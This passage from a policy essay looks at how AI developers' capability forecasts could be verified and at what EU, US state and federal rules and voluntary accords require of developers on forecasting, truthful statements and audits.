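6. When the last hash has arrived, the register draws 28 segments at random. The inspector reruns them on the developer's chips, using software that the inspector installed, and confirms the compute.
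7. The program at the neutral site checks that the final model matches the last hash, and measures its loss once. The result is 0.258.
8. The developer reveals the forecast to the register, which checks it against the hash. The inspector publishes the forecast, the interval, the result, the number of small runs and the extrapolation factor of 100.

The result falls inside the interval and corresponds to a loss of about 0.715, so the forecast was too low by 0.015. The public never sees the model, the training data or the test code, and learns only a ratio of compute from the extrapolation factor. The program measures the final model only once, so the developer can't choose the version closest to its forecast.

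If the two sides can't agree on trustworthy hardware for the last measurement, the developer could instead prove the model's loss on 100 random passages of 2,048 tokens. At the speed of *zkLLM*, a 13-billion-parameter model would take 25 hours on one chip. If proving time grows in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would take about a day on 80 chips. The developer would have to see the passages to run the model on them, so the tester could not reuse them.

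Step 6 is the least proven, because the published exact reruns cited here involved models thousands of times smaller. The inspector might have to accept results that are merely close, which leaves some room for cheating. Step 3 still depends on ordinary investigation. If the developer trained a fifteenth small model on rented chips that the inspector doesn't know about, and left it out because it didn't fit the curve, the forecast would pass every other check.

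## What AI laws and agreements require

METR could inspect Anthropic's records only because Anthropic agreed to it, but a law can make such inspections mandatory. Three things about each law matter to a verifier: whether developers have to forecast, whether their statements have to be true, and whether anyone may inspect the evidence behind them. European rules come closest to covering all three, but they keep the forecasts confidential.

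### Europe's duty to forecast

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models because these models could pose systemic risks, meaning harm across a whole society. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such risks. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter explicitly requires forecasting.

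Each signatory writes a safety framework that normally divides each systemic risk into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. As a hypothetical example, a model in a lower biology tier could explain laboratory methods, while one in a higher tier could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The framework must also contain "estimates of timelines" for when the developer reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

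An estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers. The developer must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office their unredacted framework, including the estimates, within five business days of approving it. They have to publish a summary of the framework only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The rule on summaries doesn't mention the estimates, so a signatory could withhold all of them from the public.

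Because the AI Office keeps a copy of the developer's framework, a third party has a record of the date and wording of each estimate. Signatories must also log every later change to the framework. If a developer estimated in 2026 that it would reach its next biology tier in 2029, but reached it in 2027, the AI Office could see that the estimate was off by two years.

But the chapter does not call for that comparison. The closest rule requires developers to allow a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. One suggested consideration is uncertainty about the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer with a poor record should therefore leave a wider margin, but each developer judges its own record.

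The estimates may also be too imprecise to score. The chapter does not limit how wide a range can be, and under an introductory clause, information about future developments is "subject to change". Each developer defines its own tiers, so two companies' estimates may refer to different abilities. A developer could set its next tier so high that a distant date is easy to defend.

Before releasing a model, signatories must give the AI Office a second, less specific forecast that describes in general terms how they plan to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ in capability. The chapter also lists scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models as an example of what to report. Neither provision requires signatories to report numerical estimates.

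Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a misleading reply. It could therefore ask for records of the training runs behind an estimate, but it may not have the staff to analyse them. In July 2025, the experts who had chaired the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow developments in frontier AI, and recommended a foresight unit. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, and developers that don't sign can comply with the act by other means.

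### False statements under American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws share much of their text. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

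All three are about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must do this in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

None of the three requires a forecast. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Usually every three months, they also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries can warn officials about a model before its release, but not before its training.

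California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as given by Public.law, bars a developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements made "in good faith" if they were also "reasonable under the circumstances". The New York and Illinois laws use the same words.

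This rule normally applies to a capability forecast only if the forecast is about catastrophic risk. If a developer announced that its next model would solve 70% of a set of software tasks, a state could not normally act under these laws, even if the claim was misleading. If the developer announced that its next model would be unable to help anyone make a biological weapon, the rule would apply. An honest and careful forecast would comply even if it turned out wrong. One that left out a training run pointing the other way might not, since the forecast has to be reasonable as well as sincere. The state laws are stricter in this respect than the safe harbour for company forecasts, which can protect even an insincere one.

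Developers can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why. They also have to keep the originals for five years, so an investigator can later ask for them.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the act gives nobody else a right to sue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, California's legislators amended their bill to reduce the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and add the good-faith exemption. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised more than 90,000 times California's maximum.

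### What Illinois's auditors will check

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require large AI developers to hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

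From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to commission a yearly "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section covers the framework, the reports on new models and the ban on false statements. The developer must let the auditor see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published, but can require the auditor to read the material on site and take no copies.

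This scope excludes most capability forecasts because the section does not require any. But the ban on false statements is in the same section, so an auditor arguably has to check a developer's public claims about catastrophic risk. If a developer said that its scaling curves showed no dangerous ability in the next model, the auditor could reasonably ask for the curves and the list of runs. The act leaves the auditor to decide how far to check such claims. The final report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed.

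Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state of Illinois. State officials may therefore see less than the auditor did, but the EU's AI Office is entitled to an unredacted copy of the developer's framework.

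Developers must also publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", which may help outsiders compare a developer's successive assessments.

### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should, under the accord, have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks these controls, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

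The accord does not ask for predictions of a model's abilities before training, which is a different task from monitoring the model during training. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the auditors are to judge whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A developer with a long record of bad forecasts could pass such an audit. The accord is voluntary, though the text allows that its measures may eventually become law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

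Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) from the newsletter Transformer. They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

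That last power would be hard to use without forecasts. If regulators can measure a model's capabilities only after training, they will discover a breach after the model already exists. Transformer reports no explicit forecasting duty in any of the three proposals, but officials enforcing a limit on growth would need to ask developers what capabilities they expect.

None of the proposals is law. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, already included independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If a bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

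### What developers promise in their own frameworks

Some developers promised to make forecasts before any law required them to. In its first *Preparedness Framework* (2023), OpenAI said it would forecast how risks would develop so it could prepare safeguards in time. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, Anthropic promised to forecast informally whether further training and better elicitation would raise a model's test results before the next full round of testing. Neither company promised to publish these forecasts or report their accuracy. Both have since revised their frameworks, so these promises are evidence of what developers were once willing to offer, but not of their current commitments.

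The European duty has made such promises more specific. METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on the Code, that developers can copy. It has a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

All three state laws require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and New York can fine a developer that doesn't. If a developer promised in its framework to make a forecast before every large training run, skipping one would break the law, and from 2028 an auditor in Illinois would have to check for skipped forecasts. This gives a cautious company a reason to leave forecasting out of its framework. A company that has signed the European Code could put its estimates in a separate document for the AI Office and leave them out of the framework it publishes in the United States.

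### A duty to forecast and no public record

| Law or agreement | Must the developer forecast? | Must its statements be true? | May anyone inspect the basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, with the AI Act | Yes, when its models will exceed their present risk tier | Fines for misleading replies to official requests | The Commission, on request |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, about catastrophic risk and its own framework | No audit |
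| New York's RAISE Act | No | Same as California | No audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | Same as California | A yearly auditor from 2028, checking compliance |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | No | No rule | An outside auditor, checking controls |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (proposal) | None reported | None reported | Government evaluations |
| MONITOR Act (proposal) | None reported | None reported | Government evaluations, with approval before release |
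| SAFE AI Act (draft) | None reported | None reported | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Developers' own frameworks | Promised in some early versions | State laws ban false claims of compliance | The Illinois auditor from 2028 |

Europe requires developers to make forecasts, but it doesn't require anyone to compare them with results or publish the comparison. Auditors in Illinois will have access to confidential records, but the state doesn't require forecasts for them to check. As a result, none of these arrangements lets the public learn how often a developer's forecasts come true.

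### For and against compulsory disclosure

The New York State Senate makes the main argument for mandatory disclosure in the findings of its bill. It says that major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information, so the government needs mandatory, standardised disclosures. The argument is stronger for forecasts than for frameworks, because developers can choose to publish only the forecasts that came true. A company that discloses alone also helps its rivals. Requiring every large developer to disclose the same facts reduces this disadvantage, because each learns about the others too.

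Opponents can reply that legal duties make companies say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies worried about misleading statements will avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exemption reduces this danger but does not remove it, since a company may not want to defend its good faith in court. However, the objection applies to policing voluntary statements. Anthropic still described its risks at length in its prospectus, months after SB 53 took effect, because securities law gave it strong reasons to warn investors.

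Those warnings were too vague to test, and a better objection is that required forecasts could be too. A developer can comply by giving a range so wide that it is almost useless. It may also give a later date for a dangerous ability than it expects, since an early one invites questions from officials. Registering and scoring the forecasts would discourage both practices. But regulators could also write the wrong measure into law, and developers might then improve their scores on it while other abilities went unmeasured.

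Companies also object to following different rules in different states. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin offered the original FRONTIER Act partly to avoid this. Illinois has partly addressed the objection by letting developers comply through any federal law that requires equivalent audits and incident reports.

The most serious objection to immediate publication is secrecy, because an estimate of when a model will reach a new tier reveals a company's plans. This is a weak objection to confidential filing, which signatories of the European Code have already accepted, and it becomes much weaker over time. Once a developer has released a model that reaches the tier, rivals can see the ability for themselves, and the AI Office could publish the old estimate beside the actual date. If the latest date in the range passes and no model has reached the tier, the estimate was wrong,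 and the AI Office could publish that as well.
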